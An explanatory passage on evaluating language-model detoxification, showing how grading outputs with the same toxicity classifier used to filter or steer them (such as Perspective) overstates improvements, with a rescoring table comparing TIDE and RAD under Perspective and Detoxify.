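If researchers use the same classifier to reduce toxicity and to measure the result, they will count the toxic answers it misses as non-toxic. In the earlier example of a hostile prompt, the program kept sampling until an answer passed the filter, and about 9 per cent of the released answers were toxic. An experimenter who measured toxicity with the same filter would find none, because every released answer had already passed it.

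The same thing can happen less obviously when an experimenter tries many steering coefficients and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score. Some coefficients score low because the text is polite, and others because it is abusive in ways the classifier misses. Flattery scored low in the HEXACO experiment for a similar reason. The more coefficients the experimenter tries, the more likely they are to pick one that scores low because of the classifier's errors.

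For years, researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for new classifiers and detoxification methods, then used Perspective to grade the results. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could therefore score better than one that had not. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

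Rescoring outputs with a second classifier can show how much of an improvement depends on the classifier used for guidance. Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective to guide TIDE, then rescored the same outputs with Detoxify. The table shows how much lower TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was than RAD's.

| Model | Scored with Perspective (%) | Scored with Detoxify (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 3 |
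| Qwen3-4B | 48 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-2 Large | 25 | 6 |

TIDE kept a clear advantage in Qwen and Gemma but lost most of it in GPT-2 Large. RAD had no access to Perspective while it ran, so the first column probably overstates TIDE's advantage in GPT-2 Large. Because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, a classifier trained on labels from another source would be a better check.

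Human raters can provide a more independent test, but toxic text that a filter has missed is hard to find. In the example of 1,000,000 outputs, the filter alone releases 971,200, of which 1,000 are toxic. Raters would have to read about 9,700 randomly chosen outputs to find ten toxic ones. They could probably find more by concentrating on outputs that scored just below the threshold or that a second classifier flagged, but they would still need to read a random sample to catch the kinds of abuse that both classifiers miss.
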